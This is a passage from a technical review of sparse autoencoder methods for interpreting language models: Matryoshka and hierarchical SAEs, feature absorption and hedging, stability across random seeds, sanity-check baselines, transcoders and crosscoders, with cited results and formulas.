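| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

In the earlier post, at layer 8 and with about half as many latents, the absorption rates were roughly 0.03 and 0.29. The gap varies with the setting but is large in both cases. All these figures come from the spelling task whose thresholds Shi and colleagues question.

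The results for composition are less dramatic. Bussmann and colleagues measured it by averaging each latent's cosine similarity to its most similar neighbour, and the average was substantially lower for Matryoshka SAEs. They also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done. These explained 55% of the variance in the directions of a plain BatchTopK SAE with 36,864 latents, but 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka latents have fewer components in common, but a small meta-dictionary can still explain much of the variance in their directions.

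Matryoshka SAEs also did well on tests of practical use. One test gave a classifier only the most relevant latent for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, on topics such as profession, sentiment and programming language. Matryoshka SAEs beat plain BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level and beat all the other designs when few latents were active. They also beat all six alternatives on two tests of concept erasure. The first trained a classifier on deliberately biased data, for example where nurses are always women, then removed the latents that carried gender and checked whether the classifier could still identify the profession. The second removed the latents for one class and checked whether classifiers for other classes still worked. When a language model was given a written explanation of each latent, it predicted where the latent would fire about as well for Matryoshka SAEs as for plain ones.

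The main drawback is slightly worse reconstruction, which the worked example predicts. An SAE that avoids absorption uses two latents where an absorbing SAE uses one, so it will look worse in any comparison that fixes the number of active latents. Nabeshima makes this point and concludes that such comparisons are the wrong measure. In these comparisons, Nabeshima's Matryoshka SAEs often performed like ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size.

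When Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted the next token about as well as it did with reconstructions from a plain BatchTopK SAE, at least when many latents were active. They suggest that the Matryoshka SAE loses less of what the model uses, even though it loses more of the activation overall. Training with five sizes took about 50% longer.

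Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on networks trained only on chess or Othello games, where researchers can list in advance the board facts a good dictionary should contain. Nobody can do this for a language model. Nesting gave no clear advantage, as Matryoshka SAEs matched the other designs when few latents were active and fell somewhat behind at 150 or more. Bussmann and colleagues think the decline may be because the chess network's activations have only 512 dimensions, and they put more weight on their Gemma results. Nesting may also have given no advantage because facts about individual squares have little of the parent–child structure it protects. Even so, this was the closest check of a trained network's latents against an independent list of features.

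### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE's latents form a flat list that doesn't show which narrow latents refine which broad ones. A researcher who wants a tree has to work out the links by comparing when latents fire. For the ordinary TinyStories SAEs, Nabeshima linked a broad latent to a narrower one in a larger dictionary if their activity was similar enough where the narrow one fired. Some narrow latents matched several broad ones, and the displayed tree kept only the best match.

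Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make the links part of the dictionary. They start from a finding by Park and colleagues about how language models represent categories. The direction for "corgi" is roughly the direction for "dog" plus a second vector that says which kind of dog, and the second vectors for different breeds lie in a space of only a few dimensions. In the hierarchical SAE, each broad latent therefore has a small SAE of its own:

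x̂ = sum over active broad latents j of [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ · SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ]

The term zⱼdⱼ is the broad latent's usual contribution, its value times its direction. The matrix Vⱼ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers. The small SAE uses one of its 16 or 64 sublatents to represent them, and Uⱼ turns the result back into a full-sized vector. If the broad latent is inactive, its small SAE doesn't run. A sublatent for "corgi" under a latent for "dog" therefore can't fire unless the "dog" latent does, which rules out the form of absorption in which a child latent suppresses its own parent.

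Muchane and colleagues still had to make sure that the broad latents meant something and didn't merely switch on the small SAEs. They added the error of the broad latents alone to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, which is in effect a Matryoshka loss with two sizes and little weight on the smaller one. Another term discourages overlap between broad latents, and a third encourages sparsity. Muchane and colleagues aren't sure that either of these two terms works as intended, although the overlap term does prevent latents from going permanently silent.

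The structure saves a lot of computation. A dictionary of about 16,000 broad latents with 16 sublatents each has over 250,000 sublatents, but only 32 broad latents are active on any token, so only 32 small SAEs run. The broad layer still accounts for most of the computation.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of broad latents. Some improvement was expected, because each of the 32 active broad latents can also activate a sublatent, giving the hierarchical SAE up to 64 latents per token against 32 for the ordinary one. Muchane and colleagues attribute the improvement to this added capacity. The hierarchical SAEs also showed less absorption on the first-letter task, and their absorption rose more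 slowly as the dictionary grew.

They also tested whether the SAE learns redundant latents for the same concept in different languages. They had another model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared an average of about 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary one. This improvement is modest, but it was similar for every other pair of languages.

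The learned families are readable, although Muchane and colleagues note that some low-level latents remain hard to interpret. Many sublatents are details of their parent or topics associated with it, rather than kinds of it. A broad latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another, for airports, has sublatents for US airports, airport size and the token "airport". A third, for the San Francisco Bay Area, has a sublatent for Stanford. The architecture forces each sublatent to fire only with its parent, so this pattern would hold even for badly chosen pairs. Each sublatent also has exactly one parent, so a concept that belongs under two broad ones needs two copies.

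Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder decides in one step which latents should fire. Theirs uses matching pursuit, a much older algorithm, to pick them one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the part still to explain.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with that part.
3. Record its contribution and subtract it.
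4. Repeat with what is left, up to a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. The error never rises from one step to the next, a property that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces to the original work on matching pursuit. A researcher can therefore use more or fewer latents after training to get a finer or rougher description from the same dictionary, whereas an SAE trained to use exactly k latents can get worse when k changes.

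The dictionary contains no parent–child links. Costa and colleagues want it to capture a pattern they call conditional orthogonality, in which directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but directions at the same level may overlap. For example, "dog" would be perpendicular to the vectors that distinguish breeds, while two similar breeds could have similar vectors.

Subtracting in steps suits this pattern, but it doesn't rule out absorption. In the earlier example, a latent of length 1 along p + c has an inner product of about 1.41 with the input, while separate latents for p and c have 1 each. The encoder would therefore pick the absorbing latent first if the dictionary contained it. We need experiments to find out whether training produces such latents.

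Costa and colleagues built a test with 20 known features: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs and plain BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents' directions into the children but kept the similarities between siblings roughly right. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but gave siblings negative similarities that weren't in the data. Nabeshima's toy model had shown the same fault on a small scale. The negative similarities probably arise because the parent's latent points partly in the direction of each child, so each child's latent has to subtract its siblings' directions. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities within them, but it failed too when siblings overlapped strongly.

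The data fit the pattern that this SAE was designed for, so success there is weak evidence about real networks. Most of the evidence from trained networks comes from image models and image-text models. On four of them, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than the alternatives with the same number of latents. The latents it used together on one input also overlapped less, although its dictionary as a whole overlapped more. In a model trained on pictures and captions, ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each, while the matching-pursuit SAE learned many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues report only preliminary results for text-only models. They say that they did not set out to propose a superior SAE, that the method may suit some data badly, including categories with no hierarchy, and that picking the best latent at each step may not give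 the best combination.

### From one size to a series of sizes

Bussmann and colleagues argue that nesting lets researchers train a dictionary as large as they like and still have usable broad latents in it. As Matryoshka dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of their benchmark scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell. Nesting removes the need to pick one size, but this doesn't imply that any of the nested sizes is the correct one, and Bussmann and colleagues don't claim that it is. The individual latents could still change as the dictionary grows, even if the scores hold steady.

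The researcher still has to choose the dictionary sizes and their weights. Bussmann and colleagues chose five equally weighted sizes as a reasonable compromise between benchmarks. Using three sizes, or giving the small sizes less weight, increased absorption but improved the language model's predictions from rebuilt activations. Using ten sizes reduced absorption slightly but made predictions and readability worse. All three results fit the condition that λ must be below w, because each change alters how much of the loss rewards the parent for firing. A plain BatchTopK SAE is the limiting case with one size, so a researcher can move gradually from one design to the other.

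The early latents also depend on the larger dictionaries trained with them. In one variant, Bussmann and colleagues stopped the larger dictionaries' reconstructions from influencing the smaller dictionaries' latents during training. This reduced absorption when few latents were active, but worsened classification, the removal of biased associations and the model's predictions. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE therefore differs from a small SAE trained alone.

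In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related dictionaries for its Gemma 3 language models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that training used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because earlier work had documented that it reduces absorption. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page also credits Matryoshka training with detecting more useful concepts and resolving flaws, but gives no figures to support this.

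McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, describe another use of the ordering, which is to initialize dictionaries that span several layers. Training these dictionaries from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they started with the first latents from each layer's SAE. Initially this produced many near-duplicates, because the first latents at different layers often represented much the same concept. They then skipped latents too similar to one already taken from an earlier layer.

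The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 are nested, but they still come in several sizes and sparsity levels, so users have to choose a total size and an L0. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, each at two levels of sparsity. At four layers of each model, the residual stream SAEs range from about 16,000 to a million latents, at three levels of sparsity.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tries to reduce the dependence on such settings by finding a small core of latents to reuse. The method starts with a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B and estimates how strongly each latent in the smallest nested size affects the model's next-token prediction. The smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect becomes the core. The method then trains a new SAE with the core's encoder directions frozen and everything else reset, and repeats the cycle. After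 seven cycles, 197 latents had been in the core in both of the last two cycles. SAEs built around them at several sparsity levels outperformed ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks. Selecting latents by their effect on predictions ties the core more closely to the network than relying on reconstruction alone. But each new SAE inherited the old core's encoder directions, so the survival of these 197 latents doesn't show that independent training runs would have found them.

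## Is the hierarchy in a nested dictionary also in the network?

The Matryoshka loss would put broad latents before narrow ones even if the network did not distinguish between broad and narrow categories, so the order of a trained dictionary is weak evidence about the network. The evidence would be stronger if the same broad and narrow latents reappeared with different settings, random seeds or training text, and if the network treated the two kinds differently.

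### Changing the sizes and weights

The researcher chooses the nested sizes and their weights in the loss. Bussmann and colleagues varied both, while Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, used five fixed sizes and varied only the weights. Both groups compared benchmark scores, which can stay the same while the latents change, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the same latents appear when the sizes or weights change.

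Feature hedging, the tendency of small dictionaries to merge features that occur together, gives a theoretical reason to expect the latents to change.

Suppose the smallest nested size is a single latent, and consider only inputs that contain a parent feature p. A child feature c is also present with probability q. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let the latent always have the value 1. If its decoder direction is p, the reconstruction is perfect without the child and misses c with it, so the average squared error is q. If its direction is p + qc, the reconstruction contains slightly too much of c when the child is absent and too little when it is present. The average error is then

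(1 − q)·q² + q·(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

The mixture's error is smaller than q whenever the child occurs at all. At q = 0.5, the error drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so training favors the mixture over the clean parent. Letting the latent take the best value for each input doesn't help, because the best direction at q = 0.5 is then about p + 0.62c, which contains even more of the child.

The amount of mixing depends on q, which is a property of the dictionary's training text. Retraining the dictionary on text where the child is more common would tilt the parent's latent further towards the child, even though the network is unchanged.

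In a Matryoshka SAE, the larger reconstructions partly correct this. The child has its own latent there, so including c in the parent's direction only causes errors when the child is absent. Let the full reconstruction have weight 1 and the one-latent reconstruction have weight w. If the parent's latent still has the value 1 and the child's latent supplies whatever is missing when the child is present, the total error is lowest when the parent's direction is p + tc, where

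t = wq / (w + 1 − q)

At q = 0.5, t is 0.17 for w = 0.25, 0.33 for w = 1 and 0.44 for w = 4. Raising w, the weight on small sizes, reduces absorption but increases hedging. In this example, the direction of the "parent" latent depends on w, which the researcher chose.

### How much hedging happens in practice?

Chanin and colleagues saw hedging in SAEs with one latent, trained on artificial data with two features. When the second feature was a child of the first and accompanied it 20% of the time, the latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty made no difference, because mixing in the child doesn't make the latent fire more often. Hedging also occurred without a hierarchy. If the two features tended to occur together, the latent picked up some of the second, though in this case a strong penalty could prevent it. If they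 tended to occur apart, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second. An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features.

One experiment measured hedging in a language model by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unextended copy. If an old latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The measure was how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus their movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536 latents.

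In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to CSS files (web page style sheets). The old latent that lost most to it was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. These were ordinary SAEs, so the measurements don't show how much a Matryoshka SAE hedges. But the smallest nested size in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma dictionary is 2,048 latents, well within the range where ordinary SAEs hedge most.

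To remedy this, Chanin and colleagues propose giving the smaller sizes less weight. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder direction and hedging adds it, so the right weight could make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the small size gave almost perfect latents. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment tested whether the loss would pull the SAE away from it. When the children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, the parent's latent still contained some of the most common child and slightly absorbed the rarest.

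Chanin and colleagues then trained balanced Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with ten seeds for each setting. The weight on each dictionary size was a fixed multiple of the weight on the next larger size. With a multiple of about 0.75, these SAEs did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE at classifying with one latent, removing one class without disturbing others, and avoiding feature splitting. Absorption stayed low. Higher multiples worked better for removing biased associations, which Chanin and colleagues can't fully explain.

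They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but leave this to future work. Tuning weights this way is reasonable for someone who wants a better tool. It doesn't make the latents less dependent on the method, because the benchmarks now help determine them too.

### Do independent training runs find the same latents?

Changing the random seed is a simpler test, since a dictionary's seed has nothing to do with the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

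Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's latents still had no counterpart in the other eight.

This looks inconsistent with Leask and colleagues' control comparison, in which 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to smaller dictionaries and a different design. The earlier SAEs used an L1 penalty, while most of theirs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents on each token. They also found more agreement between seeds when they used L1 penalties. So the "features" appear much more stable across seeds with some designs than with others.

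Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew, though we would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were converging on a fixed set of true features. Agreement rose with longer training, which tends to increase absorption, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason for the disagreement. If they are right, reducing absorption through nesting won't necessarily make latents more stable.

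The latents that appeared in only one SAE were harder to interpret on average, but many were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description accurately predicted when it fired. The other SAE had no similar latent. A single training run therefore misses many latents that a researcher would have accepted as features.

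Paulo and Belrose did not test Matryoshka SAEs. The early latents might be more stable, because in their experiments the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs. But many unshared latents also fired often, so this is little more than a guess.

The distillation study described earlier, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did retrain Matryoshka SAEs repeatedly, but how many latents recurred depended heavily on sparsity. It reports little recurrence when the target was between 20 and 80 active latents per token, and substantial recurrence at 160 and 320. Training broke down at 640. The low recurrence is striking because each new SAE inherits the core's encoder directions, which should favour recurrence. The 20 to 80 range includes the 40 active latents that both Bussmann and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues used in Matryoshka experiments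 on Gemma.

The 197 directions in the final core seem to be useful. The new SAE kept using the distilled core during training, but almost stopped using its core when the researchers replaced these directions with random ones. However, each cycle relearned the latents' thresholds and decoder directions, so a latent that "recurs" may fire on different tokens or contribute a different direction. A proper test of stability would run the whole procedure from several independent starting points and compare the resulting cores.

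### Comparing trained dictionaries with partly random ones

Readable latents and good benchmark scores could still suggest that a dictionary captures something real, even if its latents vary between runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores are reliable evidence of this.

They began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, which had random directions. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the Matryoshka SAE and two other designs recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The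 TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency and missed some of the most common.

These features occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy for nesting to exploit. The result shows that a Matryoshka SAE can fit data fairly well without finding the features, but it doesn't show that a Matryoshka SAE fails on hierarchical data. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, which is artificial data with more structured correlations. The Matryoshka SAE again did worst, with an average similarity between true and learned features of 0.31 at 20 active latents, compared with 0.64 for TopK. This is much less encouraging than Bussmann and colleagues' result, in which a Matryoshka SAE recovered a tree of 20 features.

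On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The third had fixed, random encoder directions, so it could learn only the threshold at which each latent fires and what that latent adds to the reconstruction.

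| BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 160 active latents | Trained normally | Decoder kept near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classification accuracy with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. A separate test measures how accurately written descriptions predict when a latent fires. The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88 on this test, and the normal SAE scored 0.90.

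Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones, and that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The first conclusion is too strong, because their significance tests, across two models and three layers, favour the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

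The baselines are also less random than their name suggests. Training can keep a direction at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still give it a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, and classification and written descriptions depend mostly on that. Freezing the encoder is a harder test and shows a clearer gap.

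The more modest conclusion still holds despite these objections. A latent can have a convincing description and a respectable score even when training did little to determine its direction, so neither the description nor the score is good evidence that the direction belongs to the network.

Korznikov and colleagues did not run the frozen baselines for Matryoshka SAEs, so we don't know how much of the Matryoshka advantage in classification and concept erasure would remain in a nested dictionary with random parts. Running these baselines would take fairly little compute, and they recommend the same comparison for any new design.

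### Are the broad latents good units?

A different approach is to decide first what a dictionary is for, and then derive the tests from that. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that latents should form a basis of atomic interpretable units, meaning a set of basic items in which a person can express an explanation of the model's behaviour. They derive five requirements:

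- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

This doesn't solve the problem of granularity, because somebody still has to choose the level of detail. Zhang and Wang assume that each layer has an appropriate number of concepts, and show that a dictionary with too few or too many latents must violate at least one of the five requirements. But they define the concepts as those we want to explain at a stated level of detail. A dictionary could meet all five requirements for a person's concepts and still divide things differently from the network. Zhang and Wang accept that the requirements are not sufficient for causal use.

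Zhang and Wang's experiments are more informative about nested dictionaries. They evaluated over 600 SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, and sampled more than 28,000 latents. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, and a language-model judge then used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly the latent fired on them. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Zhang and Wang divided the latents of each SAE into quarters by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activity on an input.

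| Correct rankings | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Most dominant quarter | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Second quarter | 65.2% | 64.5% |
| Third quarter | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Least dominant quarter | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Across all designs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. This small difference persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fired equally often, and swapped the language models. In Matryoshka SAEs, the early latents contribute the most, so many of the dominant latents are probably the broad ones that nesting is meant to protect. Nesting did not make the dominant quarter easier to describe. The gap in Matryoshka SAEs is narrower than in BatchTopK only because the other quarters scored lower.

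Hedging would produce this pattern, since a latent that mixes a parent with its children is hard to describe. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is larger in plain BatchTopK SAEs, which have no small nested sizes. Broad categories may be harder to describe in general.

Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents more often have near-duplicates, meaning latents whose decoder directions have a similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times its expected share of such pairs. In one pair they examined, from a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they rarely fired together. Adding the same amount of either decoder direction to the network's activations, in places where neither latent was active, had almost the same effect on the network's output (a similarity of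 0.94), even though the latents' top examples would suggest two separate features.

So the dictionary contained a distinction that made little difference in the network's later layers, at least on the roughly 20 prompts they tried. They call this feature sharding. A researcher who looked only at when latents fire would not have noticed it.

### A hierarchy in the text or in the computation?

One reply to these results is that we shouldn't expect a sharp line between the text's hierarchy and the network's. Learning that corgis are dogs helps a model predict text, because many of the words likely to follow "corgi" are likely to follow any mention of a dog. Park and colleagues' finding about the directions for "dog" and "corgi" suggests that language models store some categories hierarchically. If so, a nested dictionary that picks up the text's hierarchy may also be picking up the network's.

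The network plausibly has the same hierarchy for some categories, but plausibility alone doesn't show which ones. The network may ignore many distinctions that are obvious in the text and rely on groupings that no person would think of.

The other reply is to give up the claim about the network. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. A latent that helps classify text or erase a concept is useful even if another seed would have produced a different one. Peng and colleagues, whom Zhang and Wang cite, argue that SAEs are most valuable for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, and shouldn't be judged on tasks where researchers already have labels. I see no conflict between this and the evidence on seeds, though that evidence is a reason to train several dictionaries when searching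 for unknown concepts.

The simplest experiment that could separate the two kinds of hierarchy is to train the same nested dictionary on a network with random weights, running on the same text. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found SAE features even in randomly initialised transformers. If the "dog" and "corgi" latents also appeared in the random network, with the same relation between them, the trained network's computation couldn't be what produces that relation.

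Another test is to keep the network fixed and change the dictionary's training text, for example by making corgis ten times as common among the dogs. The network's own "dog" direction can't change, so any shift in the dictionary's "dog" latent comes from the method. The hedging formula predicts how large the shift should be in the simple case.

Neither experiment shows that the network uses the categories. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the parent and the child separately. If the parent is a real unit, adding its direction should affect later layers in much the same way whichever child is present. Swapping one child for another should change only the behaviour that depends on the difference between them. If swapping children changes nothing, the finer level exists only in the dictionary, as with "the" and "whose".

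The erasure tests on Matryoshka SAEs come close to this, but they measure the effect on classifiers that researchers trained on the activations, not on the network's later layers. The distillation study estimates each latent's effect on the model's predictions separately, so it can't show whether a parent and its child play different roles. An SAE's training doesn't answer the question either, because its loss depends only on the activations at one layer, not on how the network uses them.

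## Do transcoders and crosscoders find the network's own steps of computation?

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents could therefore describe steps in the computation, such as "when the text mentions a surname, add this direction". A crosscoder shares one set of latents among several layers, or among several models.

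### Predicting a layer's output from its input

Each layer of a language model has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP then processes each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the residual stream.

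MLPs make it hard to trace a circuit with SAEs. A latent after the MLP usually depends on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of its link to a latent before the MLP varies from text to text. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a researcher who finds that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one text. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames would fail to activate it in other texts.

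Other researchers had proposed transcoders earlier, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study them in detail. If x is the input to the MLP, a transcoder computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + c

and training makes the following loss small:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of z)

These are the formulas of an SAE, except that the error term compares the result with MLP(x) instead of x. The transcoder is a wider MLP in which few neurons are active at a time.

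This makes the links between latents much simpler. Latent i in an early layer adds its value zᵢ times its decoder direction dᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j in a later layer reads the stream with its encoder direction eⱼ. Leaving aside paths through attention, the contribution of i to j is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the text, but the second depends only on the two dictionaries, so a researcher can compute it once and learn how the latents interact on any input.

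To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked latents at random from a transcoder for GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what they responded to without reading any text on which they fired. The connections into one latent pointed to an opening bracket, then a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it fired on semicolons inside academic citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

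They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder latents for one MLP recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. But the full transcoder did worse than the original MLP. When they added latents one by one, performance fell sharply at the 24th, which raised the probability of all years about equally.

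### Are the latents better than those of an SAE?

Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents without knowing which kind each was. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a difference too small to mean much. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which a language model described each latent and scored the description's accuracy. The paper also tests a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map of the input, W·x, to the output of the latents.

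| With 32 active latents per token | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M: accuracy of descriptions | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia 160M: increase in prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B: accuracy of descriptions | 80.5% | not given | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B: increase in prediction loss | 1.60% | not given | 0.53% |

The second and fourth rows give the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. On Pythia, the plain transcoder has much better descriptions than the SAE but raises the loss slightly more. With 64 active latents, it raises the loss nearly twice as much as the SAE does. The skip transcoder raises the loss least, so its advantage in fidelity depends on the linear map. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of that map to future work. A researcher who traces a circuit through the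 latents alone would miss whatever the map contributes.

Transcoders showed about as much feature absorption as SAEs, although the measurements were noisy. Paulo and colleagues expected this because a transcoder changes what the dictionary predicts but keeps the same pressure toward sparsity.

Better descriptions are also weak evidence that the latents are the network's own units, because partly random SAEs also score well on such tests. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a network whose units are known. Each of its MLPs outputs a combination of at most K vectors from a fixed list. An SAE with as many latents as there are vectors could represent these outputs exactly, and its task is easier than the transcoder's because its input is the output it has to reconstruct. The transcoder still did better on every metric, for both K = 4 and K = 16, in runs with three random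 seeds. It did better even when it could not represent the MLP exactly.

This is good evidence that a layer's input contains information about its units that is hard to recover from the output alone. But this network was designed to compute in sparse steps, which suits a transcoder well. We still want to find out whether the MLP of an ordinary language model works in a similar way.

### One latent for several layers

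The residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so SAEs trained on neighbouring layers find many of the same features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical network in which two features are present at five successive layers. Partway through, the network combines them into a third feature, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe this, and most of the links between them would only show that a feature persists. A crosscoder could describe the same network with three latents, one for each feature.

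It does this by giving each latent one value per token but separate directions at every layer. If aₗ is the activation at layer l, then

f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

The loss sums the reconstruction errors across all layers. Its sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its decoder directions, so a latent that writes strongly to many layers is penalized more than one that writes to a single layer.

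Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss, at least with large budgets. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually before and after it. Even where a latent stayed strong, its direction often drifted from layer to layer, so the crosscoder was grouping more than copies of one vector.

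Later work casts doubt on how many layers these latents span. *fmxcoders* reports that a standard crosscoder's decoder directions have similar lengths across layers, but that only one or two layers on average effectively determine each latent's value. A latent that has decoder directions at every layer may therefore detect something at one layer and reconstruct whatever tends to accompany it at the others.

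The cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained dictionaries in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP there and of every later MLP. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer l and ŷˡ for the predicted MLP output,

zˡ = σ(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹→ˡz¹ + D²→ˡz² + … + Dˡ→ˡzˡ

Here σ sets values below a learned threshold to zero, and D¹→ˡ holds the directions that latents at layer 1 write to layer l.

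| | Reads | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | one activation | the same activation |
| Per-layer transcoder | one MLP's input | that MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | activations at several layers or in several models | the same activations |

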